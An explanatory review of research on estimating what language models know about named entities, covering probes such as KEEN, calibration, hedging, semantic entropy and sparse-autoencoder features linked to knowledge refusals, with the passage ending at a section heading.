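# Estimating what a language model knows about an entity, and testing its hedging against that estimate

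## What does it mean for a language model to know about an entity?

A large language model produces text one fragment at a time, using patterns that training has left in its parameters. Those parameters hold far more about some people, cities, films and companies than others, perhaps hundreds of facts about a head of state and none about a village goalkeeper. Researchers call such named things entities, and a line of work that took shape around 2024 tries to estimate how much a given model knows about a given entity. Researchers usually check an estimate against how often the model answers correctly and how often it qualifies an answer or declines to give one. The practical concern behind this work is hallucination, in which a model presents a false or invented statement as fact.

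The wording of an answer can be a poor guide to what the model knows. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) used the same short prompt to ask four sizes of Bielik, a family of open Polish models, to say in one sentence who a person was. Some prompts named stars such as the footballer Robert Lewandowski, and others named invented people with plausible Polish names in the style of "Roman Lewandowicz". The models wrote a confident sentence of biography either way. Of 2,520 answers about athletes, a third were about invented people and another third about real but obscure ones, yet only two answers declined, one hedged, and the remaining 99.88% were flat assertions.

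Asking for a single sentence may have discouraged expressions of doubt, but Google's Gemma-4-12B, given identical prompts, still declined to answer in all five attempts for 24 of the 42 invented athletes. Tone therefore depends heavily on how a developer trained the model, and readers cannot tell from the tone of Bielik's answers which athletes are real. However, a simple classifier using the models' internal activity distinguished the famous athletes from the invented ones almost without error, even in the smallest model.

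### Four things that "knowing" can mean

Telling famous names from invented ones is far from knowing facts about the entities they name. A model may recognize Barack Obama's name from its training data, which is called *familiarity*, but contain almost no information about him. It may contain many facts about him, such as his party and his years in office, but lack the one a user asks for, such as the city of his birth. It may even contain that fact, in the sense that it ranks Honolulu above other cities, and still write "Chicago". Recognizing a name, knowing many facts, knowing a particular fact and answering correctly are therefore different, and measuring one can mislead us about the others.

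A model can recognise an entity without reliably knowing facts about it. The small Bielik models usually identified a famous athlete correctly but then added an honour the athlete had never won, such as a world championship for Lewandowski. The largest model, with 11 billion parameters, gave fully correct answers in all five attempts for 19 of the 42 famous athletes, while the smallest, with 1.5 billion, did so for none. Brzezinka's strict marking also counted some answers as wrong because a length limit had cut them short, but the gap remained wide under more lenient marking, with 33 athletes for the largest model and 6 for the smallest.

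A model can get many facts about an entity right and still get others wrong. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, asked Pythia 12B, an open model, twelve questions about George Washington, and it answered two thirds of them correctly. In a free-form biography, it correctly described him as a military man and the first president, but wrongly stated that he was educated at the College of William and Mary. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describe a similar failure in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper in his field that he did not write. It declined to name one by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher.

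The Chicago error comes from *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which uses it to illustrate how knowledge can produce a falsehood. Obama's name and Chicago often occur together in training text. That association can help a model complete one sentence about him correctly, but it can also lead the model to complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". The model could make this error even if it had also learned that he was born in Honolulu.

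A model can also answer correctly by guessing. A model with no information on Brenda Johnston may still complete her birthplace as "Portland", and some such guesses will be correct. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) faced this problem in *Do I Know This Entity?* when they sorted entities into known and unknown. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest. They acknowledge that lucky guesses may have put some entities in the wrong group.

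### From a name to an answer

To look for knowledge inside a language model, we need to know where in its computation to look. The model cuts text into *tokens*, which are often pieces of words. GPT-2, for instance, splits "Napoleon" into "N", "ap" and "oleon". The model represents each token as a list of numbers and revises that list in a series of *layers*, 48 of them in the largest GPT-2. The list for one token at one layer is a *hidden state*. A hidden state has 1,536 numbers in the smallest Bielik model and 4,096 in the largest.

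Leaving out some technical details, a layer changes a hidden state by addition:

new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information only from earlier tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a block of artificial neurons that processes each token on its own. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

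Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, worked out how a model gets from a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by" to "Apple". They studied two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts for each that the model completed correctly. Later papers, including one by Cheang and colleagues, summarize the result in three steps. Early layers enrich the representation at the last token of the entity's name, attention carries the information to the end of the prompt, and upper layers extract the attribute that the prompt asks for.

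The evidence for enrichment comes from translating hidden states back into vocabulary. In GPT-J, the hidden state at the last token of "Joe Montana" translated into words such as "football", "NFL" and "quarterback", which need not appear in the prompt. In the upper layers, close to half of the fifty top-scoring words also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the entity. When Geva and colleagues cancelled the contribution of the early MLPs in GPT-2, that share fell by about 88%, compared with less than 30% when they cancelled attention.

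Blocking attention from the end of the prompt back to the name tests the step that carries information about the entity forward. In the middle and upper layers, this lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. The relation ("is owned by") reaches the end of the prompt before the information about the entity. In the original account, the relation then works like a query, so attention carries the information and extracts the right attribute in one operation. Attention does select the attribute at this point, moving it to first place from an average of around thousandth among the words that the enriched hidden state favoured.

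Researchers who want to know what a model holds about an entity usually read the hidden state at the last token of its name. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the last token is the first with access to the whole name. For example, "N" could begin many names, but the hidden state at "oleon" can draw on all of "Napoleon".

Geva and colleagues studied only correct predictions and saw the extraction pattern in roughly 70% of them. Ferrando and colleagues found a similar route in Gemma 2, a newer model from Google. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) ran related tests on 17 models. Early MLPs mattered most in the GPT and LLaMA families, as expected. In models based on Alibaba's Qwen, early attention contributed more than the MLPs did, though still at the last token of the name. The evidence for reading at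 that token is therefore stronger than the evidence for which component puts the information there.

### Probes and interventions

The most common tool for reading hidden states is the *probe*, a small classifier or regression that researchers fit to those states. For example, they might collect a hundred names about which a model answers questions well and a hundred about which it fails, and record the hidden state at the last token of each name. They then fit a weight for each number in the hidden state so that the weighted sum is high for the well-known names and low for the others. If the same weights also separate names not used in the fitting, the hidden states carry information about what the model knows, or at least about something correlated with it.

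Researchers often score a probe by its *AUROC*, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives two known entities scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two unknown ones 0.7 and 0.2. The known entity scores higher in three of the four possible known-unknown pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. An AUROC means little unless we know what the probe was trying to tell apart. It is easy to tell famous names from invented ones, but hard to tell right answers from wrong ones. On the harder task, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) found in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that published confidence measures mostly score between 0.70 and 0.85.

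*Calibration* is a different property, the agreement between confidence and accuracy. If a model is calibrated, about seventy of every hundred claims it holds with 70% confidence are true. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that is right 60% of the time and attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for picking out the errors, so its AUROC is 0.5.

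A good probe shows that information is available in a hidden state, but not whether the model uses it. To test that, researchers *intervene* by altering the computation and observing the effect on the output. They can block attention to a name, for example, or use *steering*, which multiplies a chosen direction (a fixed list of numbers) by some strength and adds it to the hidden states. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 about an invented basketball player, Wilson Brown, the model declined to answer. They then added a direction that is normally active on names the model knows, at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's instruction, and the model made up an answer.

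### Hedges, refusals and repeated answers

A *hedge* is wording that lowers the commitment to a claim, such as "probably" or "I think". The linguist George Lakoff's founding work on hedges, from 1973, challenged the view that sentences are simply true or false, according to *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026). Hedges attach to single claims, so a reply may state flatly that Obama is an American politician and add "I think" only to his year of birth. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) grades the decisiveness of a claim as the probability that a reader would assign to the claim from its wording alone.

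In a *knowledge refusal*, the model goes further and declines to answer because it lacks information. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays (they treat the name as unknown to the model), it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of such a sports figure. The same model also refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, but it does so because the mixture gives off toxic gas, so that refusal is not evidence about what it knows. Models learn to refuse out of ignorance largely in later training. When Haiku had to continue the phrase "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside the chat format, it wrote "Pickleball".

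Judging whether a hedge is in the right place requires measuring the model's confidence independently of its wording. The usual measure is consistency. Yona and colleagues sample 20 more answers to each question and define *intrinsic confidence* in the original answer as one minus the share of those samples that contradict it. If the original answer is "1961" and five of the 20 samples name another year, the confidence is 0.75. A sample that says "August 4, 1961" counts as agreement because it doesn't contradict "1961".

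*Semantic entropy* measures the spread of a whole set of answers rather than scoring any one of them. The procedure in *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) is to sample several answers, group those that mean the same, and compute the entropy over the groups. In the simple version that *HalluScan* (2026) uses, the probability *p* of a group is its share of the answers, and the entropy is −Σ *p* log *p*. Suppose we ask a model five times who Roman Lewandowicz is, and it says a footballer three times, a boxer once and a ski jumper once. The shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the entropy (with natural logarithms) is about 0.95. Five answers that agree would give 0, and five that all differ would give 1.61. Without grouping by meaning, three phrasings of "he is a footballer" would count as disagreement.

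The largest Bielik model's semantic entropy averaged 0.26 for famous athletes and 0.97 for invented ones, so its answers about invented athletes vary more from sample to sample, even though they sound confident. But a model can be consistently wrong. If it says Obama was born in Chicago in all twenty samples, it has full intrinsic confidence and zero semantic entropy.

### Three routes to an estimate

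We can estimate how much a language model knows about an entity by questioning the model or looking up how famous the entity is. With access to the model's internals, we can also read its activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer.

| Route | What it needs | Cost | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning the model | Questions with known answers, or repeated samples of each answer | Several runs per entity, plus marking | Anyone who can send the model prompts |
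| Public popularity | A count such as Wikipedia page views | Close to nothing; the model never runs | Anyone |
| Reading activations | Hidden states and, usually, a probe | One pass over the name, after the labelling and fitting | Whoever holds the model's weights |

Questioning the model is the most direct method and the standard for judging the other two, but it is laborious. Gottesman and Geva prepared an average of about five questions for each of 3,472 entities, with several wordings of each question and a list of acceptable answers. Sampling needs no answer key, but it takes many more runs and usually a second model to decide which answers agree.

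Popularity is easy to measure but gives only a crude estimate of what a model knows. In the same experiments, page views correlated with a model's accuracy about an entity at only 0.25 to 0.32 across six models, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. KEEN probes on hidden states reached 0.58 to 0.68. One problem is that an entity's page-view count is the same for every model. Lewandowski's count doesn't change between the smallest and largest Bielik models, though they differ greatly in how reliably they describe famous athletes.

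A probe on activations can register such differences before the model has written anything. Running the probe takes little compute, but somebody must first question the model about many entities to obtain the labels it is trained on. A harder limit is access, because companies offer closed models through an interface and don't release the weights. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) points out that even the probabilities a model gives to its next words are often hidden, and repeated sampling is expensive. Lindsey and colleagues could trace the inside of Claude 3.5 Haiku because they worked at Anthropic, which makes it. Researchers elsewhere study hidden states in open models such as Gemma, Llama, Pythia and Bielik, often in small versions. For closed models, they have to rely on what the model writes and how famous the entity is.

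## How can that knowledge be estimated before the model writes anything?

The KEEN (Knowledge Estimation of ENtities) probes that did better than page views work from an entity's name alone. Gottesman and Geva presented the method in November 2024 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. A KEEN probe converts the hidden states that a model computes while reading the name into an *entity knowledge score* between 0 and 1.

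### Accuracy on questions and accuracy in biographies

Gottesman and Geva trained separate probes to predict how well a model answers questions about an entity and how accurately it writes about the entity at length. For questions, the target is a simple share:

question accuracy = questions answered correctly ÷ questions asked

For writing, the model composes a biography, software splits the text into separate claims, and the target is again a share:

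biography accuracy = true claims ÷ all claims

Pythia 12B answered 8 of the 12 questions about George Washington correctly, so its question accuracy for him is 0.67. Its biography of him contained 35 claims, of which about 26 were true, giving it a score of 0.74.

The two numbers can differ because researchers choose the questions, while the model chooses what goes into a biography. A model that wrote only that Washington was a military man and the first president would score a perfect 1, even if it knew nothing else about him. Biography accuracy therefore measures how far we can trust what the model writes about an entity, not how many facts it knows.

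### How KEEN turns a name into a score

Gottesman and Geva first put the name at the end of a short sentence, such as "This document describes Napoleon". The extra words keep the name out of the first position, where the hidden state often has peculiarities unrelated to the entity. They then take the hidden state at the last token of the name ("oleon", in GPT-2) from three neighbouring layers about three quarters of the way through the model, such as layers 23, 24 and 25 in a 32-layer model. The exact choice of layers matters little as long as they aren't too early. In a check on two models, the last three layers did about as well, but the first three did clearly worse.

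The next step scales every number in the hidden state to between 0 and 1. Suppose the seventh number at layer 23 ranges from −2 to 6 across all the entities and is 4 for Napoleon. Its scaled value is (4 + 2) ÷ 8, or 0.75. If the same number's scaled value is 0.70 at layer 24 and 0.80 at layer 25, the average over the three layers is 0.75. Repeating this for every number gives a single list, *z*, which is as long as one hidden state and is the input to the probe.

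The probe multiplies each number in *z* by a learned weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a sigmoid, a curve that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

score = σ(θ · *z*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

Here θ is the list of weights. A sum of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a sum of 0.7 gives 0.67, which is Washington's target. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the squared difference between score and target. For Washington, the squared difference would be 0.01 for a score of 0.57 and 0.09 for a score of 0.37. When Gottesman and Geva left out the sigmoid, the scores bunched around 0.5.

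They also built a version that is easier to interpret. It translates the hidden states into vocabulary, as in the "Joe Montana" experiment, and gives the probe one number for each of the 30,000 to 50,000 tokens the model can write. A smaller version keeps only the fifty most influential tokens and trains a new probe on those.

A probe on hidden states has 4,096 to 5,120 weights for most of these models, more than the number of entities available to train it. It could therefore memorise its training examples, so only its scores for entities left out of its training data count as evidence.

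### The questions, the biographies and the models

Gottesman and Geva took the 3,472 entities for the question probes from PopQA, a public dataset of questions about people, places and works. They took facts about each entity from Wikidata, a public database, and used handwritten templates to turn a fact such as (Napoleon, place of birth, France) into "Where was Napoleon born?" They report an average of 5.3 questions per entity, although the counts in their appendix give about 5.5.

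The templates cover 42 kinds of fact, but some apply to more entities than others. The genre question applies to 1,979 entities and the director question to 1,196, compared with 977 for place of birth. The score therefore leans towards knowledge of films and other creative works. The appendix also lists the same wording, "In what [place] was [name] born?", for both place of birth and place of death. If this is not just a misprint, the model was asked where someone was born and graded on where they died for up to 343 entities.

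The model gets credit for a question if its reply to any wording of the question contains an accepted answer. This generous marking makes the target closer to the share of facts a model can be prompted to produce than to the share a user would see after asking once.

For the biographies, Gottesman and Geva used an existing dataset of 500 people. In *FActScore*, Yih, Zettlemoyer and colleagues had automated splitting a text into claims and checking each one. They ran their method on 6,500 texts from 13 models, which they estimated would have cost $26,000 with human checkers. In the KEEN experiments, a claim counts as true only if the person's Wikipedia page supports it, so a true claim that the page omits counts as an error.

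Gottesman and Geva split the entities in the question set into 2,223 for training, 555 for choosing settings and 694 for the final test, with no entity in more than one group. They used GPT-2 XL, from 2019, and five models from 2023: two sizes of Pythia, two of Meta's LLaMA2, and Vicuna 13B. They also tried a smaller Vicuna but left it out of the main results because it answered questions poorly and behaved inconsistently.

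### How closely the scores follow the model's answers

The table gives each predictor's correlation with question accuracy for entities in the test set. "Attention output" is a probe of the same design that reads only what the last attention layer adds.

| Model | Page views | Attention output | KEEN, fifty tokens | KEEN, hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
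| Pythia 6B | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| LLaMA2 13B | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

KEEN has the highest correlation for every model, although the attention probe comes close for Pythia 6B. The comparison with page views is a little unfair because Gottesman and Geva used raw view totals. Correlation measures how well a straight line fits, and these totals are so unequal that a few celebrities dominate the fit. The logarithm of the views would be a stronger baseline.

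Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for. For Pythia 12B, 0.64 squared is about 0.41, so the KEEN score accounts for about 41% of the variation in question accuracy between entities. Page views account for about 8%. If the scores and accuracies followed a bell curve, you could tell which of two random entities the model knows better about 72% of the time by choosing the one with the higher KEEN score, and about 59% of the time by choosing the one with more page views. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

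KEEN's advantage over page views looks smaller when we consider the size of the errors. Based on the squared errors that Gottesman and Geva report, a typical KEEN score misses the true question accuracy by 0.20 to 0.25, depending on the model, compared with 0.23 to 0.29 for page views. If an entity scores 0.6, the model could easily answer 40% or 80% of the questions about it correctly.

Some of this error comes from measuring accuracy with only five or six questions per entity. Suppose a model could answer 60% of all possible questions about Napoleon, and we asked it five at random. The share it got right would typically differ from 60% by about 22 percentage points through chance alone. Even a perfect estimate of the model's knowledge would therefore often disagree with the measured accuracy.

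On biographies, the hidden-state probes reached a correlation of 0.77 for Pythia 12B and 0.66 for Vicuna 13B, the only two models tested. Page views reached at most 0.36. These results rest on much less data than the question results. Holding out a fifth of the 500 people would give a test set of 100, but the p-values reported for Vicuna fit a test set of about 40. At that size, Vicuna's true correlation could plausibly lie between 0.44 and 0.81.

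Gottesman and Geva then used the probes trained on questions, unchanged, to predict biography accuracy. The correlations were 0.60 for Pythia and 0.62 for Vicuna. Only one person appeared in both the biography dataset and the training questions, so the probes cannot have succeeded by memorizing individuals. This is the best evidence that KEEN captures something general about an entity, because a probe that had only learned which PopQA questions are easy would have had little basis for predicting biography accuracy.

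The probes' rankings of entities transferred to a new kind of text better than their exact scores did. For Pythia, a probe trained on biographies was typically off by 0.12, while the probe trained on questions was off by 0.27. A score of 0.7 can therefore be read as "70% of the claims will be true" only if the probe was trained on the kind of text being scored. The scores also fall as a model hedges on more questions about an entity, and rise when the model is trained further on text about that entity.

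### Scores that crowd towards the middle

KEEN tends to score little-known entities too high and well-known ones too low. Entities mostly score between 0.1 and 0.5 when the model answers fewer than half the questions about them correctly, and well below 1 when its accuracy is nearly perfect. For example, LLaMA2 7B answered 86% of the questions about "Reds" correctly, but KEEN scored the entity 0.48. For "Recovery", the accuracy was 17% and the score was 0.25.

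Gottesman and Geva suggest that capturing the full spread may require a more complex predictor. That could help, but any method that minimises squared error will make predictions closer to the average when its information is incomplete. With a correlation of 0.64, the best straight-line predictor reproduces only about 41% of an entity's distance from the average. If the average accuracy is 0.5, it will give entities with perfect accuracy a score of about 0.7 and those with zero accuracy about 0.3. Stretching the scores afterwards would widen their range without improving the ranking.

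Names like "Reds" and "Recovery" are also ambiguous in isolation. "This document describes Recovery" doesn't indicate whether Recovery is an album, a film or something else. The questions usually narrow this down, because only certain kinds of work have a director or a performer. Low scores for such names may partly reflect this ambiguity, and the model may know the work well once a question makes clear which one is meant.

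### What the influential tokens show

The vocabulary version of KEEN performs as well as the version that reads hidden states, so we can look at its weights for hints about what the probe relies on. For Pythia 12B, tokens that raise the score include "Players", "Senator", "Quantum" and "nationality". For Vicuna 13B, they include "athlet", "developer", "GitHub" and "Movie". The tokens that lower the score are mostly fragments, such as "lys", "jo", "16" and "imi" for Pythia, and "sle", "ppings" and "istol" for Vicuna.

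Gottesman and Geva found that the score-raising tokens usually ranked above the score-lowering ones in the translated hidden state for entities about which the model answered every question correctly. The order was usually reversed for entities about which it answered every question wrongly. They suggest that the hidden states of little-known entities contain less content, so they translate into fragments instead of concepts. This would fit the account in which early layers enrich a name with related information, since those layers would have little to add to a name the model has rarely seen.

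The lists also include tokens that name kinds of entity, such as "movie" and "athlet". If Vicuna answers questions about films and athletes better than questions about villages, a probe could raise its correlation by detecting the kind of entity, without detecting how well the model knows a particular film. A few of the tokens that lower the score are whole words rather than scraps, such as "circadian" for Pythia. The fifty-token probes keep most of the correlation but lose up to 0.11, so the influential tokens are only part of what the full probe uses.

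### From entities to single questions

A KEEN score is an average, so it doesn't show which facts are missing. In Gottesman and Geva's example, the score might indicate that a model will be 55% truthful about Napoleon, but not that it can't name the military academy he attended. The method also doesn't apply to questions without an entity, such as how exercise influences mental health.

Reading the hidden states after the whole question, instead of after the name, lets the estimate depend on what the user wants to know. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) did this with six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of each question, let the model answer, and marked the answer right or wrong.

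Their probe is even simpler than KEEN. They average the hidden states for correctly answered questions, average those for wrongly answered ones, and subtract to get a direction, *w*. The score for a new question is its position along that direction, measured from the midpoint *μ* between the two averages:

score(*h*) = (*h* − *μ*) · *w* / ‖*w*‖

If hidden states had only two numbers, and averaged (3, 1) for correct answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones, the direction would be (2, 0) and the midpoint (2, 1). A question whose hidden state is (2.5, 4) would score 0.5, because it lies 0.5 past the midpoint along that direction, on the "correct" side. The second number doesn't affect the score because its average is the same for correct and wrong answers.

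The score has no upper or lower limit and is not a probability, so Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues judge it by AUROC. They found each direction using trivia questions and tested it on other subjects. For comparison, they prompted each model for its confidence as a percentage, and they trained a classifier on *embeddings* of the questions. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes to represent a text's meaning, so this classifier does not use the hidden states of the model it is predicting. The table shows the lowest and highest AUROC across the six models.

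| Test questions | Hidden-state direction | Embedding classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| General trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| A notable person's year of birth | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| The country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| The country that won an Olympic event | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

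The questions about people and cities are close to a test of entity knowledge. Every question about a person asks for a year of birth, so only the name and a short description, such as "politician from South Africa", vary. A direction learned from general trivia still predicted which people's birth years a model would get right, with an AUROC as high as 0.83. Mistral 7B's highest-scoring correct answers were about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. Questions that the models answered with "I don't know" scored lowest, below those they answered incorrectly.

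The direction beat the best rival on people for all six models. The margins in Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' table are 6 to 12 AUROC points, although they report 10 to 22. The largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, had the strongest signal on trivia and Olympic medals, but not on people, as they conclude it did overall. On people it scored 0.71, behind four of the five smaller models, including the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 at 0.80.

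No method could predict success on the school mathematics problems, although the direction did well on simple sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?" (0.78 to 0.86). Unlike recalling a birth year, solving these problems takes several steps, and the hidden state at the end of the question may come too early to predict success because the model has not yet worked through them.

It remains open whether a question-level probe can supply what KEEN lacks. Showing that it can would require asking about many facts for the same person and checking that the score drops for the ones the model doesn't know, but the sets on people, cities and medals each ask only one kind of question. Some of the directions learned from these narrow sets were almost at right angles to one another, which Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take as a sign that a probe trained on one subject may learn cues specific to it. The direction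 learned from general trivia transferred best. Its performance was already robust with 160 questions, and 2,560 did as well as the full set of more than 48,000.

### Asking about a particular answer

If researchers already know the correct answer, they can ask the narrower question of whether the model is about to write it. Wang, Song and Ge (2025), in *Token Knowledge*, trained probes to predict whether a given token would appear in the next twenty tokens the model generated. For example, after the prompt "Hepatitis B vaccine is used to immunize against", Llama 3.1 8B wrote a reply containing "virus" but not "bacteria", so a probe should predict "virus" and not "bacteria".

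On facts left out of training, probes on the middle layers were right 91% to 99% of the time across eight models. Asking the models directly, with a few worked examples, gave 54% to 72%. The task is much easier than KEEN's, so these high accuracies aren't directly comparable with KEEN's correlations. In the main dataset, the token to reject is a random meaningful word that didn't appear in the reply. Most random words have nothing to do with hepatitis, so a probe could do well by checking whether the word suits the topic. Wang and colleagues chose the hard pair, "virus" and "bacteria", by hand for a small preliminary test.

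Predicting a word is also different from predicting a correct answer, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. If a model is about to write that Obama was born in Chicago, a perfect token probe will give a positive result for "Chicago". The probe tests knowledge only when someone supplies the correct answer, "Honolulu", and checks whether the probe predicts that it will appear. Wang and colleagues used the probe this way to speed up an existing measure of how well a model has mastered a fact, skipping the prompts for which the probe predicted that the correct answer wouldn't appear. Checking with the probe took a tenth as long as the full calculation, and the average mastery score rose by 7.4 points. The rise doesn't show that the measurement improved, because skipping prompts a model is likely to fail raises its average anyway.

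Jinno, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Cosine Similarity as Logits?*, test single facts without training a probe. They have the model process an incomplete fact, such as "deer is a kind of", and separately process every candidate answer. They then rank the candidates by how closely their hidden states point in the same direction as the incomplete fact's. Because the model processes each candidate only once, GPT-2 could test 93,003 incomplete facts against about 41,000 candidates in 16 minutes. They estimate that an earlier method, which scores every pairing of fact and candidate, would have taken about 330 days.

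That makes it feasible to map which facts a model holds across a whole database, but only roughly. For a model with 6.7 billion parameters, the method ranked the correct answer first for 9% of the facts, compared with 22% for an established test based on the model's next-word probabilities. The rates were much closer for ranking the correct answer in the top ten (35% and 36%).

### Estimating knowledge without running the model

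All of these methods need the model's hidden states, which companies don't release for closed models. Sharma, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Knowledge Probing of Large Language Models by Adapting Pre-trained Embeddings*, replaced them with embeddings from a separate, freely available model. They wrote facts as sentences, such as "Garifuna is a population of Guatemala", and asked the target model whether each was true. They then fitted a linear layer to predict the target model's answers from the embeddings. This predictor, called PEEK, can predict answers for a database of facts without running the target model again, and it works for closed models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o.

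Results varied widely between the two databases. On DBP100k, the best embedding predicted GPT-4o-mini's verdicts with 91% accuracy, compared with 67% for always guessing the more common verdict. For GPT-4o, the figures were 89% and 69%. On YAGO310, accuracy fell to 60% for GPT-4o, compared with 51% for guessing, and was 71% for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 68%. None of the embeddings could predict the verdicts of Llama 3.3 70B, which were close to random on these facts.

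One explanation for why a separate model could predict what GPT-4o knows is that both learned from much the same internet, so facts that are prominent for one are likely to be prominent for the other. Sharma and colleagues add that the data used to train the embeddings may have included text written by GPT models, which would give the predictor an advantage that might not last.

Sharma and colleagues also found that embeddings predicted Llama 3.1 8B's verdicts on DBP100k better than Llama's own hidden states did, with an AUROC of up to 0.81 compared with 0.61. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that hidden states did better on people and cities. The results may differ because the two groups divided their data differently. Sharma and colleagues split each database at random, so the test facts resemble the training facts. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested on the same kind of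 trivia they had trained on, embeddings did better for five of their six models as well. Hidden states did better only when the test topic differed from the training topic. An embedding is enough to learn which topics a model is good at, but this is of little use on an unfamiliar topic, where the model's own hidden states still provide useful information.

Every trained estimator also depends on someone's definition of what counts as knowing. For the two databases, PEEK records whether a model accepts a true sentence, which is easier than producing the fact unaided. KEEN gives credit if the model answers any wording of a question correctly, while Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues grade a single answer to a single wording. Such choices can change the result a great deal. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for deciding whether a model knows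 an answer, keeping the model, dataset and prompt the same. In the worst case, the methods reached the same decision only 7% of the time. Even a single method could be inconsistent, with agreement between its own decisions falling to around 40% when only the order of the answer options changed.

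## Which internal signals mark an entity as known, and do they control refusal?

A KEEN score combines thousands of numbers, so it doesn't show which part of a model's activity reflects what it knows, or whether that activity affects what the model writes. Ferrando and colleagues searched the hidden states of Gemma 2, which Google released in 2024, for directions that are active on names the model knows, or on names it doesn't. They then altered those directions to see whether the model would refuse more or fewer questions.

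### Splitting a hidden state into features

The individual numbers in a hidden state are hard to interpret, because each one usually contributes to many unrelated concepts. A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, is a small neural network that tries to separate those concepts. Researchers train it to rewrite each hidden state as a much longer list of *features*, almost all of them zero, and then to rebuild the hidden state from the few that aren't:

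*a* = JumpReLU(*x* · *E* + *b*)

*x̂* = *a* · *D* + *c*

Here *x* is the hidden state, *a* is the list of feature values and *x̂* is the rebuilt hidden state. Training sets *E*, *D*, *b* and *c*. JumpReLU replaces every value below a learned threshold with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training minimises the error in the rebuilt state plus a penalty for each active feature:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ × (number of active features)

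Without the penalty, the SAE could use thousands of features at once, and none of them would need a clear meaning. Nobody decides in advance what the features will represent, so researchers have to infer each feature's meaning from the text that activates it.

Each row of *D* is a direction with as many entries as the hidden state. If only two features are active, with values 3 and 2, the rebuilt state is three times the first feature's direction plus twice the second's, plus *c*. Raising a feature's value by α therefore amounts to steering, because it adds α times the feature's direction to the hidden state.

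### Features for known and unknown entities

Ferrando and colleagues took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had Gemma 2 complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They sorted the entities by their rule of at least two attributes right or all wrong, and recorded which SAE features were active at the last token of each name. Every feature then received a *separation score*:

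unknown score = share of unknown entities that activate it − share of known entities that activate it

Suppose a feature is active for 70% of unknown players and 5% of known ones. Subtracting the second share from the first gives its unknown score for players, 0.65. Reversing the subtraction gives its known score, -0.65.

To find features that work for more than one type of entity, the researchers ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four types. A feature that scores 0.65 for players, 0.60 for films, 0.70 for songs and 0.20 for cities counts as 0.20, so it ranks below one that scores 0.40 on all four. They also discarded features that were active on more than 2% of random tokens.

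In the 26-layer, 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off. The most general features were also in the middle layers. The best known-entity feature is active on "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and the best unknown-entity feature is active on "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The activity of these two features was almost unrelated to how predictable each token was, so they don't simply respond to unlikely wording.

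These features are good but imperfect detectors. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested both on 800 entities not used to select them. The known-entity feature reached an AUROC of 0.87 and the unknown-entity feature 0.75. Ferrando and colleagues tested them on the titles of 283 songs released after the model's training cutoff. The unknown-entity feature was active for 53% of the titles and the known-entity feature for 6%, so many unfamiliar titles activated neither.

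### Steering refusals in Gemma 2

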